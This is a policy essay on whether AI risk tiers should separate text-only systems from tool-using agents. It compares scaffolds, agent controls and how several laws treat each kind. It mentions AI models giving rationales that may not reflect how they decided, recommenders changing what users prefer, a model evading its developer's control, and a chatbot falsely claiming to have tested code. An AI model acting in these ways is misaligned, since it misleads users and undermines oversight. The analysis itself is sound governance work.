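# Text output versus action as a basis for tiering AI risk

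## What separates a system that writes from a system that acts?

Under risk tiering, a law or policy sorts AI systems into classes, called risk tiers, and places the same level of obligation on every system in a class. In the lowest tier, an operator may have to do little more than tell people that they are talking to a machine. In the highest tier, the operator may have to test the system before release, document how it works and keep staff on hand who can stop it. One popular criterion for sorting systems is whether they only write or also act.

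Most of the systems at issue are built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot shows that text to a person. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a database, without a person carrying out each step. Agent controls are safeguards for such systems. A sandbox confines the agent's programs to a sealed-off part of a computer, and permissions limit which files, accounts and services it can access. IBM's *What are AI agents?* also recommends a log of the agent's actions, a way for people to interrupt it, an identifier that lets outsiders trace the agent to its developer and user, and human approval before major steps such as a mass email or a financial trade.

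Several governance schemes, including Singapore's framework for agentic AI, prescribe such controls for agents but not for text-only systems, which are deployed AI systems whose outputs affect the world only when a person reads them and acts. People do follow such systems' advice, run the code they suggest and change their minds in response to good arguments. The exclusion is still appealing because a text-only system cannot take any of these actions itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, notes that chatbots often cause harm when users act on what the model wrote, for instance by deploying malicious code, while agents can cause harm directly, for instance by hacking a website on their own. It is disputed whether this difference justifies treating the two kinds of system differently.

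### How text becomes action

A language model emits text and does nothing else, and this holds just as much for the model inside an agent. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, is blunt about it: "The model never runs anything on its own." The work falls to the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The procedure goes like this:

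1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools and the inputs that each one accepts.
2. The model emits a tool call, which is text in a set format that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The scaffold reads the tool call and runs the operation it names, say a database query or a change to a file.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model.
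5. The model emits another tool call or a final answer, and the scaffold keeps going round until no more calls come.

Nothing outside the conversation can change until the scaffold runs the operation, and no person needs to be present when it does. Some tools run on Anthropic's own servers, where, according to Anthropic, a single request can trigger several searches or code executions before a reply comes back. A user may therefore see a paragraph of text and not know that a dozen operations preceded it. In general, the interface is a poor guide to whether a system can act, since 12 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued are chat applications.

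Anthropic's *Bash tool* documents a tool for running commands in a shell (the program behind a terminal window). In one example, a user asks for a list of all Python files in the current directory, and the model produces the command `ls *.py`. This command is harmless because it prints the names of the files that end in ".py" and changes nothing.

Suppose first that the surrounding software is a chat window. It displays `ls *.py` on the screen, and nothing more happens until the user does something. The user might copy the command into a terminal, type a different one, or close the window. The model never receives the names of the files unless the user reports them.

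Now suppose the model produces the same characters, `ls *.py`, but the surrounding software passes them to a terminal. The terminal runs the command and returns two filenames, `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`. The software adds these to the conversation, and the model can use them in its next message, perhaps in a command that opens one of the files.

Anthropic's interface puts tool calls in a special wrapper, so the output that triggers an action there is not quite identical to ordinary text. But mini-swe-agent, a coding agent maintained by researchers at Princeton and Stanford, needs no wrapper. Gulati (2025) went through its code in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* and found that it searches the model's reply for commands and runs them. The same reply can therefore be displayed as text in a chat window or have its commands run by a program like this one.

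The example also shows that agent controls are in the application's code. If the command were `rm` instead of `ls`, it would be only a bad suggestion in the chat window, but at the terminal it would delete the files. According to Anthropic, the model determines which command to run, and the application handles everything else, including the shell, time limits and safety checks. Anthropic's sample check permits nine commands and refuses all others, including `rm`. Anthropic calls this check a tripwire for obvious mistakes and tells developers to rely instead on isolation in a container or virtual machine. That is sound advice because one of the permitted commands, `find`, can also delete files with the right option.

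Between the chat window and the free-running agent lie several intermediate designs. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, give each level a line of illustrative code:

| Level | Illustrative code | What the model's output settles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Nothing in the program's flow |
| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | Which prepared path the program takes |
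| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Which function runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | What happens next, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | What new code the machine runs |

A text-only system sits at the level of the simple processor, where Mitchell and colleagues put the human in control. This describes the program correctly but is incomplete as an account of what happens afterwards, because the outcome also depends on what the reader does with the printed text.

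### Text-only describes a deployment

The same model can run behind a chat window or a terminal, so "text-only" describes a deployment rather than the model itself. A deployment is a model together with the software and permissions an operator has put around it. In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of how regulators define agentic AI, Osmond and Jego (2026) use this point to criticize rules that single out the most advanced models. They argue that a huge state-of-the-art model used purely to generate text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal. They are right about agency, but a model without agency can still pose risks, since a stronger model writes better instructions regardless of what it is connected to.

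Adding tools to a text-only system can change its risk tier. Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot that a regulator classes as text-only, and six months later the company connects it to the refund system. The model has not been retrained, so earlier tests of its answers still describe it, but the classification is now wrong, and so is any list of safeguards derived from it. A scheme that exempts text-only systems must therefore tie the exemption to a particular configuration and reopen it when the configuration changes. Someone other than the model's developer may make that change. Osmond and Jego describe a business that takes a freely available model, wraps it in an execution loop and gives it access to a live database. The business has altered the system's agency, and the developer may never hear of it.

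Public weights make the problem harder. A model's weights are the numbers that it acquired in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Writing the scaffold takes very little work. According to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*, the project page for the Princeton and Stanford program, the agent itself comes to some 100 lines of Python, its only tool is the shell, and it works with "literally any model" because it does not use the tool-calling interface. Nor is it a toy: with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, it scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair tasks. ("Any model" should be taken with a pinch of salt, since a weak model in a loop will mostly produce a long record of failed commands.)

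So a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot promise that the model will remain text-only, even by withholding the tool-calling feature. A developer who keeps the weights private has somewhat more control. Customers who reach the model through a programming interface can still wrap it in the same 100 lines, but the developer can watch their traffic and close their accounts, which it cannot do when people run their own copies from public weights. A regulator can still treat a chatbot built on such a model as text-only as long as its operator keeps it that way, but it makes no sense to extend that label to the model itself.

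### Directness of impact

What does an agent have that a chatbot lacks? The most influential answer comes from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who decline to define agency as something that a system either has or does not have. They list four characteristics, each a matter of degree, that tend to increase it, particularly in combination:

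- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to make predictions over a long horizon.

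Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system needs only the topic and works through the literature itself. The user no longer has to specify which papers matter, but also loses control over that choice.

The exclusion of text-only systems rests on one characteristic, directness of impact. Suppose a chatbot is asked to "get my restaurant out of debt within a year" and replies with a twelve-month plan in which each step depends on the one before. The request leaves the method open, the reply aims at a measurable objective, and the plan covers a long period, so the chatbot may match an agent on these three characteristics. Its impact is less direct because the owner has to carry out the plan. Exempting text-only systems therefore lets directness outweigh the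 other three characteristics, which Chan and colleagues do not propose. They also describe a system that acts but that they do not credit with agency, a factory robot that runs for long periods without an operator but whose actions affect only the product in front of it.

Directness also comes in degrees. A scaffold might show the user each command and wait for a keypress before running it, so that a human formally mediates every action. Directness is low if the user reads the commands and high if the user approves them unread, even though the software is the same. Someone who pastes every command from a chat window into a terminal unread plays the same causal role as a scaffold, only more slowly. How much the human step reduces risk therefore depends on what people do at that step, which is an empirical question that no definition of agency can settle.

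Osmond and Jego reject the idea that chatbots and agents differ by degree. They argue that the move from one to the other is a structural change, from a single pass through the model to a loop that executes the model's output, and that rules based on "levels of autonomy" blur it. Whether software executes a model's output is a yes-or-no fact that an auditor can check by reading the code, which makes it attractive as a legal criterion. But this fact only describes the mechanism. Regulators presumably care about how much of a system's output affects the world without anyone exercising judgement, which is a matter of degree for both chatbots and agents.

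The paper by Chan and colleagues describes a way that a system could cause harm by influencing people. It discusses recommender systems, which choose what a social media user sees next, and cites research showing that training them for long-run engagement can reward them for changing what their users want. The system puts items on a screen, and any harm lies in how users' preferences change.

### The dispute over the word "agent"

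Separating agents from other systems also requires some agreement on what an agent is, and there is little. *Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared leading firms' definitions across seven features, including memory, planning and learning. Autonomy was the only feature that every definition required, and the firms disagreed on what it meant. CSIS found that IBM and OpenAI do not count chatbots as agents, while the consultancy McKinsey appears to.

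The firms' own pages support this, with some complications. OpenAI's *Building agents* says that a system that only answers questions is not an agent, but becomes one once it connects to other systems and takes action. IBM excludes only chatbots without tools, memory or reasoning, and uses the term "agentic AI chatbots". McKinsey's *What is an AI agent?* calls a customer-service bot, or a model that writes a sonnet on request, "a rudimentary version of AI agents", and lists ChatGPT as an example of a "copilot" agent. Elsewhere, however, McKinsey has presented chatbots as an earlier stage that agents are replacing.

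Researchers who need a working definition have had to choose a threshold. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the 2025 survey, adopted the four characteristics and excluded systems with no meaningfully greater agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web. Staufer and colleagues set a more mechanical test, whose requirements include at least three autonomous tool calls, a free choice of tools and write access to a computer. A chatbot that searches the web and summarises what it finds fails this test, but it is not strictly text-only because software executes its searches.

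Web search is not the only case of a system that is neither an agent nor text-only. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists sentiment classifiers, which label a message as angry or pleased, alongside simple chatbots as examples of systems that are not agents. But a company may well feed those labels into software that decides which complaints get an answer, with no person reading them. In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, this is a router. A rule that exempts everything short of an agent will therefore exempt some systems whose outputs take effect without human review.

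Vendors have reasons to exploit the confusion. CSIS points out that a firm can call modest automation an "agent" to market it as transformative, or call a powerful tool-using system an "assistant" to escape scrutiny. The second practice is more worrying if safeguard requirements depend on the label.

### Risk tier and choice of controls

CSIS also recommends rigorous testing for highly autonomous, tool-using agents that touch critical systems, while "low-autonomy advisory tools" may face a less comprehensive evaluation. This is a mild form of the exclusion. It is hard to reconcile with the brief's own warning about a military planning assistant that only advises, yet alters the planning cycle, reduces debate and leaves staff unsure who is responsible for a flawed decision. CSIS does want evaluators to measure the effect on an organisation's decisions in either case, but its recommendation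 still bases the level of scrutiny on a system's autonomy, which is a separate matter from how dangerous the system is.

A pesticide and a crane may both be dangerous enough to require a licence, but only the crane needs a load limiter. How dangerous an AI system is and which safeguards suit it are likewise separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. A sandbox does little for a program that only prints text, because the program runs no commands for the sandbox to contain, but this doesn't show that the program belongs in a low tier. Similarly, a chatbot whose advice can do harm does not therefore need an emergency stop for its actions.

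Two questions therefore need separate answers: how high a text-only system's risk tier should be, given the harm its outputs can do once people act on them, and which controls suit a system whose every effect passes through a reader.

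## How do laws and frameworks draw the line?

Hardly any law mentions text-only systems by name, so whether a rule covers them depends on what triggers it. Some rules apply when a system acts, and others apply when it influences a person or a decision. Two American laws on catastrophic risk use both triggers.

To see the differences, suppose a software company sells employers an AI hiring adviser. A recruiter pastes a job description and forty CVs into a chat window, and the adviser returns a ranking, a paragraph on each applicant, and a recommendation to interview the top five. The adviser has no tools, so it cannot open the applicant database, book an interview or send a rejection. The recruiter does all of that and may ignore the ranking.

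### Rules triggered by action

The clearest example of an action trigger is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures, so it creates no legal duties of its own.

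IMDA offers no strict definition of an agent and looks instead for some independent "planning, decision-making, and action-taking". Two concepts then describe what a given agent can do. Its action-space is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach the goal. IMDA tells organisations to weigh a list of risk factors before they deploy an agent, and most of them have to do with these two concepts:

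| Factor | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Sees only public information | Needs customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Uses sandboxed or internal tools | Sends data to outside services |
| Scope of actions | Reads from a database | Writes to the database |
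| Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Selects every step itself |
| Task complexity | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |

The list also includes the complexity of the whole system and whether an outside vendor runs the agent.

IMDA writes, "Agent that can only read from a database cannot impact the database". This is true, but a person who reads the agent's answer may act on it. The framework elsewhere describes how a hallucinated inventory figure could cause later steps in a supply chain to order too much stock. A manager who saw the same figure in a chat window could place the same order.

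Reversibility has a similar limitation. IMDA applies it to changes the agent makes. For example, a meeting can be moved to another day, but a contract or a sale creates obligations that are hard to undo. This works well when the possible actions can be listed in advance, as one of IMDA's case studies shows. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests by itself (60% of tickets), needs an engineer's approval for moderately risky repairs (30%), and does not handle production deployments or security changes (10%). Nobody could draw up such a list for a chatbot, because any irreversible step would be an action its reader decides to take.

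The framework's catalogue of harms is less consistent about where text ends and action begins. Under "erroneous actions", IMDA lists an agent booking an appointment on the wrong date, which is clearly an action, and an agent "producing flawed code", which a chatbot also does when it gets a programming question wrong. IMDA worries that attackers could exploit the flaw, but they can do so only after a person or some software puts the code into use. The security hole is the same whether an agent deploys the code or a programmer copies it from a chat window, yet the framework counts only the agent's version as an erroneous action.

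In a contrasting case study, Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, has a multi-agent system that reads clients' tax filings, annual reports and property documents and drafts a memo on the source of their wealth. It makes no credit, onboarding or risk decisions, and a human reviewer validates the memo. The system therefore affects clients only through a reader, as a text-only system does. IMDA presents it as an agent with well-bounded autonomy. The framework applies because the bank built the system from agents that each extract, draft or check. It would not have applied if a single model had drafted the same memo in one pass.

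IMDA also recognises risks in chatbots. It calls the risks of agents "familiar", since agents inherit hallucination and bias from the models inside them, and it refers readers to separate guidance on testing applications built on language models. The framework is best read as a set of controls for agents, but an organisation can easily turn it into a ranking of systems. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sorts its AI systems into five levels of agency and sends the lower levels through a "lightweight governance pathway". MSD also considers data and human oversight, but a scheme like this will tend to approve a text-only tool with little scrutiny, even if the tool's advice matters a great deal.

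The framework doesn't cover the hiring adviser, which takes no actions, but it does cover the recruitment agents of X0PA, a company IMDA features as a case study. Yet the two products look much alike at the moment of shortlisting, when X0PA's agents present a matching score and a rationale, and a human recruiter decides. X0PA also trains recruiters to notice when an agent has misread an unusual career path, and IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they approve its proposals. These safeguards would suit the text-only adviser just as well because they concern the person reading the output, though sandboxes and limited permissions would add nothing in its case.

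### Influence as the trigger in the EU AI Act

European law starts with a much wider definition. Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reproduces in full, covers machine-based systems that work out from their input what output to produce. The output, such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. Content and recommendations count just as decisions do, and the system does not have to carry anything out, so a chatbot meets the definition.

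The definition determines only whether the Act can apply. The risk tier depends mainly on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. One entry covers systems for influencing elections but excludes campaign-logistics tools whose output voters never see, so a system falls into the high-risk tier under this entry because voters are exposed to its words.

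The rules for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, published on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

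In the draft, the European Commission writes that human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a provider intends a system, so "it has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A provider therefore cannot get into a lower tier by requiring a person to approve each output. Human oversight is one of the safeguards that a high-risk system must have.

The Commission rejects directness of impact as a basis for tiering. It gives no weight to the person between a system's output and the outcome when it decides how dangerous the system is, though it assigns that person a role once the system is in the high tier.

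The Act does contain an exemption that helps some text-only systems. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use escapes the high-risk tier if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting university applications by the level of study.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing a finished text.
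- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by giving a benefits official references to the relevant legal provisions.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their work performance or reliability.

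The draft relies on a recital of the Act under which a system's influence is immaterial only if the system has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, "whether human or automated". General background information can meet this test. A specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case cannot count as preparation, because the Commission considers its role decisive. That is a strong assumption, since some officials will ignore a recommendation. But a provider has to classify its product before anyone has used it, so it cannot yet observe how officials respond.

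The hiring adviser is almost certainly high-risk. Recruitment is listed in Annex III, and the Commission considers it enough that an evaluation of candidates "appreciably influences" the decision-making process. Its draft classifies as high-risk a matching and ranking tool whose users "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement algorithmic recommendations". The adviser also seems to profile applicants, since it uses their personal data to evaluate their suitability for work, and profiling would rule out the exemption altogether.

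In one of the Commission's examples, a tool connects to the company's calendar, proposes interview times and sends reminders to candidates and recruiters. It acts on the world in a way that the adviser never does, but the Commission exempts it because it performs a narrow procedural task. The draft also exempts a system that emails applicants to acknowledge their applications. For these products, tiering by influence produces the opposite order from tiering by action.

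Who reads the output also matters. A system that ranks vacancies for a job seeker falls outside the recruitment category because the candidate starts and manages the process and the employer has no control over it. The Commission accepts that such a system may still affect the person's chances. But when an employment agency's caseworkers use a system to rank candidates or suggest postings to job seekers, the Commission classifies it as high-risk. Much of Annex III protects people from decisions others make about them. Someone harmed by following a chatbot's bad career advice gets little protection from this part of the Act, and lawsuits against chatbot companies are testing what protection other laws provide.

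A recruiter might also paste the CVs into a general chatbot instead of using the specialised product. Whether that chatbot is high-risk depends on how its provider presents it. If the provider describes it as useful for practically everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements show recruiters using the chatbot to rank candidates.

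### When does advice count as a decision?

The Commission's approach has a precedent in privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Advice seems to fall outside this rule, because whoever receives it makes the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued before the EU Court of Justice in case C-634/21 that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case,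 a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how the score worked, and the agency that did know would not have to explain it. The same gap could easily arise between an employer and the vendor of a hiring adviser. Under the ruling, the adviser's ranking could count as a decision if the recruiter interviews the top five almost every time. But the bank in this case nearly always followed the score, and the Court gave no figure for how often a user must follow a score before it counts as a decision.

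A Colorado statute, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that processes personal data and produces output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The main duties apply when the technology materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan, housing or health care. To do so, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, including by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". This test applies whether software or a person announces the result.

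Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026. It replaces Colorado's earlier Anti-Discrimination in AI Act, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The earlier law regulated "high-risk" systems, a term the new one drops, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. The new duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays them. Their reach is still somewhat uncertain. The law firm Ogletree (2026) reports that the state's attorney general asked for comments on how to define "materially influence" ahead of a hearing in October.

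The hiring adviser ranks applicants and recommends five, so the statute covers it as long as the recruiter gives its output more than trivial weight. If it only summarised each CV, it would probably not be covered, because the statute excludes systems that summarise information for human review without producing a ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. This line seems reasonable, but it will be hard to enforce. A summary that leaves out an applicant's best job may hurt that applicant more than a low rank would, and the recruiter would have no ranking to question.

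Colorado also excludes general chatbots on two conditions. Nobody may have "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended" the technology for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit such use. Providers can easily write the policy, but the condition about intention is harder to meet because the statute refers to the intentions of "a person", not just those of the provider. On a plain reading, an employer that deliberately ranks applicants with a general chatbot cannot rely on the provider's policy to claim the exclusion. Colorado also regulates chatbots under a separate Chatbot Safety Act, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) covers both laws.

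The duties that follow make sense for a product that only writes, and they are quite unlike agent controls. The developer must document intended uses, known limitations and the categories of training data. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the technology and, within thirty days of an adverse outcome, explain the technology's role. A rejected applicant can ask for meaningful human review, but the employer must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must be someone who "does not default to the system output".

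California gives much more weight to human involvement in a decision. The state's privacy agency has issued rules for automated decision-making technology, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions, such as hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply only if the technology is used to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". An earlier draft would also have covered tools that substantially facilitate a human decision, but the agency dropped those words.

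A business stays outside the California rules if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads the forty CVs and then consults the adviser meets this standard. If the recruiter instead invites the top five without opening a CV, the employer is using covered technology. Colorado would cover the adviser in both cases, provided that the ranking still influenced the careful recruiter's decision. Both states recognise that advice can shape a decision, but they disagree about how much a competent reader reduces the need for regulation.

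### Advice that an expert can check

American medical law relies more on the reader's judgment than California does, but only when the reader is a health care professional. In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians with diagnosis and treatment, from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The exclusion covers software that gives recommendations to a health care professional and lets that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify.

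Having a human involved is not enough to qualify for the exclusion. If a program displays "start drug X" without giving grounds, the doctor can do little except trust it or ignore it. If it cites the guideline and the patient data behind the recommendation, the doctor can check both. The exclusion also covers only software for professionals, so a company that offers the same text to patients cannot rely on it.

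If a similar rule applied to recruitment, the hiring adviser would have a fair claim to exemption, because the recruiter has all forty CVs and can compare them with the adviser's reasons. But such a test is difficult to apply to language models. A model can write a persuasive rationale for any ranking, and the rationale may not reflect how it arrived at the ranking. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model displays may not faithfully explain what an agent did. The recruiter can still check whether the stated reasons are true and relevant, but can't tell from them whether something else, such as an applicant's name, influenced the order.

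### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, combines the two triggers in a single definition. The law requires large developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive ones, to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of behaviour:

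- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A text-only system can provide the assistance described in the weapons limb, because instructions are enough. Developers' own capability thresholds for these weapons work similarly, applying to what a model can do regardless of its tools. By contrast, the limb on unsupervised conduct practically requires an agent, because someone has to send the malicious traffic or move the stolen money. If a person does it on a chatbot's advice, the conduct has a human supervisor.

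California's definition oddly treats expert advice as potentially catastrophic for some weapons but not for hacking. Suppose a chatbot coaches a criminal through a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage. The conduct limb does not apply because the criminal types every command, and the weapons limb does not mention cyberattacks. The same attack would meet the definition if an agent carried it out without supervision. There may be a good reason for this difference, such as a belief that human attackers remain the bottleneck in cybercrime, but the definition does not include one.

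SB 53 also has an exception for public information. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This is sensible, since a developer should not be held responsible for a model that repeats a textbook. Hard cases will depend on how the word "form" is read. A model might take facts from thirty scattered papers, put them in the right order and correct a user's mistakes along the way. Even though each fact is public, the finished guide and the tutoring may not be available anywhere else. A lenient reading would exempt this help, and with it much of what the weapons part of the definition seems designed to cover. The exception also matters more for systems that write than for systems that act, because an agent's unsupervised conduct is not information.

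New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started with a similar structure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that a model had caused or "materially enabled". The harm had to result from one of the same four kinds of weapon or from criminal conduct by a model with "no meaningful human intervention". Harm that a human inflicted, for example by acting on a model's output, counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the human act was reasonably foreseeable, and other safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

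The June 2025 wording is still useful because it shows that a legislature can hold a developer responsible for text without holding it responsible for everything readers do. A reader's involvement affects whether the harm is attributable to the developer, but does not automatically rule it out.

The hiring adviser poses no catastrophic risk, whether it only produces text or also takes actions. The developer of the underlying model may still have duties under SB 53, because that law applies to frontier models and their developers regardless of any one deployment. The adviser's vendor could not remove those duties by keeping the product text-only.

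### The same adviser with tools

Now suppose the vendor connects the adviser to the employer's applicant database and email account, so it can update records, invite candidates and send rejections. The model and its ranking stay the same.

| Rule | Adviser that only writes | Adviser with database and email tools |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Outside | Inside, with write access and sent emails as risk factors |
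| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | May be making decisions, if the recruiter draws strongly on the ranking | Makes decisions if it rejects applicants by itself |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Covered if the ranking has more than trivial weight | Covered |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Outside if the recruiter is genuinely involved | Covered if it rejects applicants without such a recruiter |
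| FDA exclusion | Irrelevant, since the product is not medical | Irrelevant |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No catastrophic risk | No catastrophic risk |

The tools by themselves change the outcome only in Singapore. In the EU and Colorado, the adviser was already in the regulated class because its ranking affects applicants. Under the GDPR and the California rules, the tools matter because they let the employer remove the recruiter from the process. If the recruiter stays, reads the CVs and approves each email on its merits, the tools need not change the outcome under either set of rules.

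A tool's legal status can also change while its software stays the same. If an employer keeps the text-only adviser but doubles the recruiter's workload, the recruiter might stop opening CVs and invite whoever is at the top of the list. In California the employer would then be using covered technology, and under SCHUFA the ranking may have become a decision. The vendor and the regulator cannot detect this change from the software or its documentation. They would need records of how often recruiters depart from the ranking and how long they spend on each applicant, which IMDA recommends collecting for agents.

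## What is the best case for exempting text-only systems?

Of the rules compared above, only Singapore's framework depends on whether a system can act. A regulator who wanted the other rules to do the same could cite readers' responsibility for their own actions, the way agents fail, the poor fit of agent controls to text-only systems, and freedom of speech. None of these arguments is silly, and researchers made much the same case about far more powerful machines well before most people had used a chatbot.

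### A person in between

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer can doubt it, check it elsewhere or refuse to follow it, whereas a terminal that receives an `rm` command just deletes the file. Defenders of the exemption conclude that readers will stop some bad outputs and are responsible for what they do with the rest. Experiments are needed to determine how many bad outputs readers stop, but the claim about responsibility has a long history in law.

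The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known statement of the principle in *Causation in the Law* (1959), where they argue that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal chain, so we do not trace the harm back to whoever acted earlier. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* illustrates this with a forest fire. If a breeze spreads the flames, the person who lit the fire still caused the damage, because the breeze is a mere circumstance. But if a stranger pours petrol on flames that would otherwise have died out, the stranger caused the damage.

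English criminal law applies the principle even to dangerous goods. In *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man supplied heroin to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered when such a supplier is guilty of manslaughter and answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." The Court of Appeal quotes that answer in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). If supplying heroin does not count as causing the death, it is hard to see how displaying text could count as causing a harm that the reader chooses to do.

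Ordinary people, and not only lawyers, seem to judge causes this way. Hart and Honoré claimed as much, though they relied mostly on their own sense of English usage. Psychologists have since given people short stories, varied the details and asked what caused the outcome. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, concludes from these experiments that the principle is well founded but needs refinement. So people who say that a chatbot "only talks" are drawing on a widely shared intuition.

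However, the principle protects the earlier actor only if the later act is free, deliberate and informed. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, an act is not fully voluntary if the person lacks relevant knowledge, acts under duress or has no fair choice. Deception is the obvious problem for chatbots. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* describes a hypothetical government department that takes young offenders to the seaside and tricks them into believing they are supposed to vandalise some yachts. A criminal court would treat the youths as "innocent agents" and the department as directly responsible, as if it had used a mechanical device.

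A milder deception can be enough for criminal liability. In the *Field* litigation, a murder case, the defence accepted that someone could be criminally liable for encouraging a weak swimmer into the water by falsely promising to rescue them. The swimmer chooses to enter the water but is wrong about how dangerous it is. A user who runs a command because a chatbot falsely claimed to have tested it is in a similar position.

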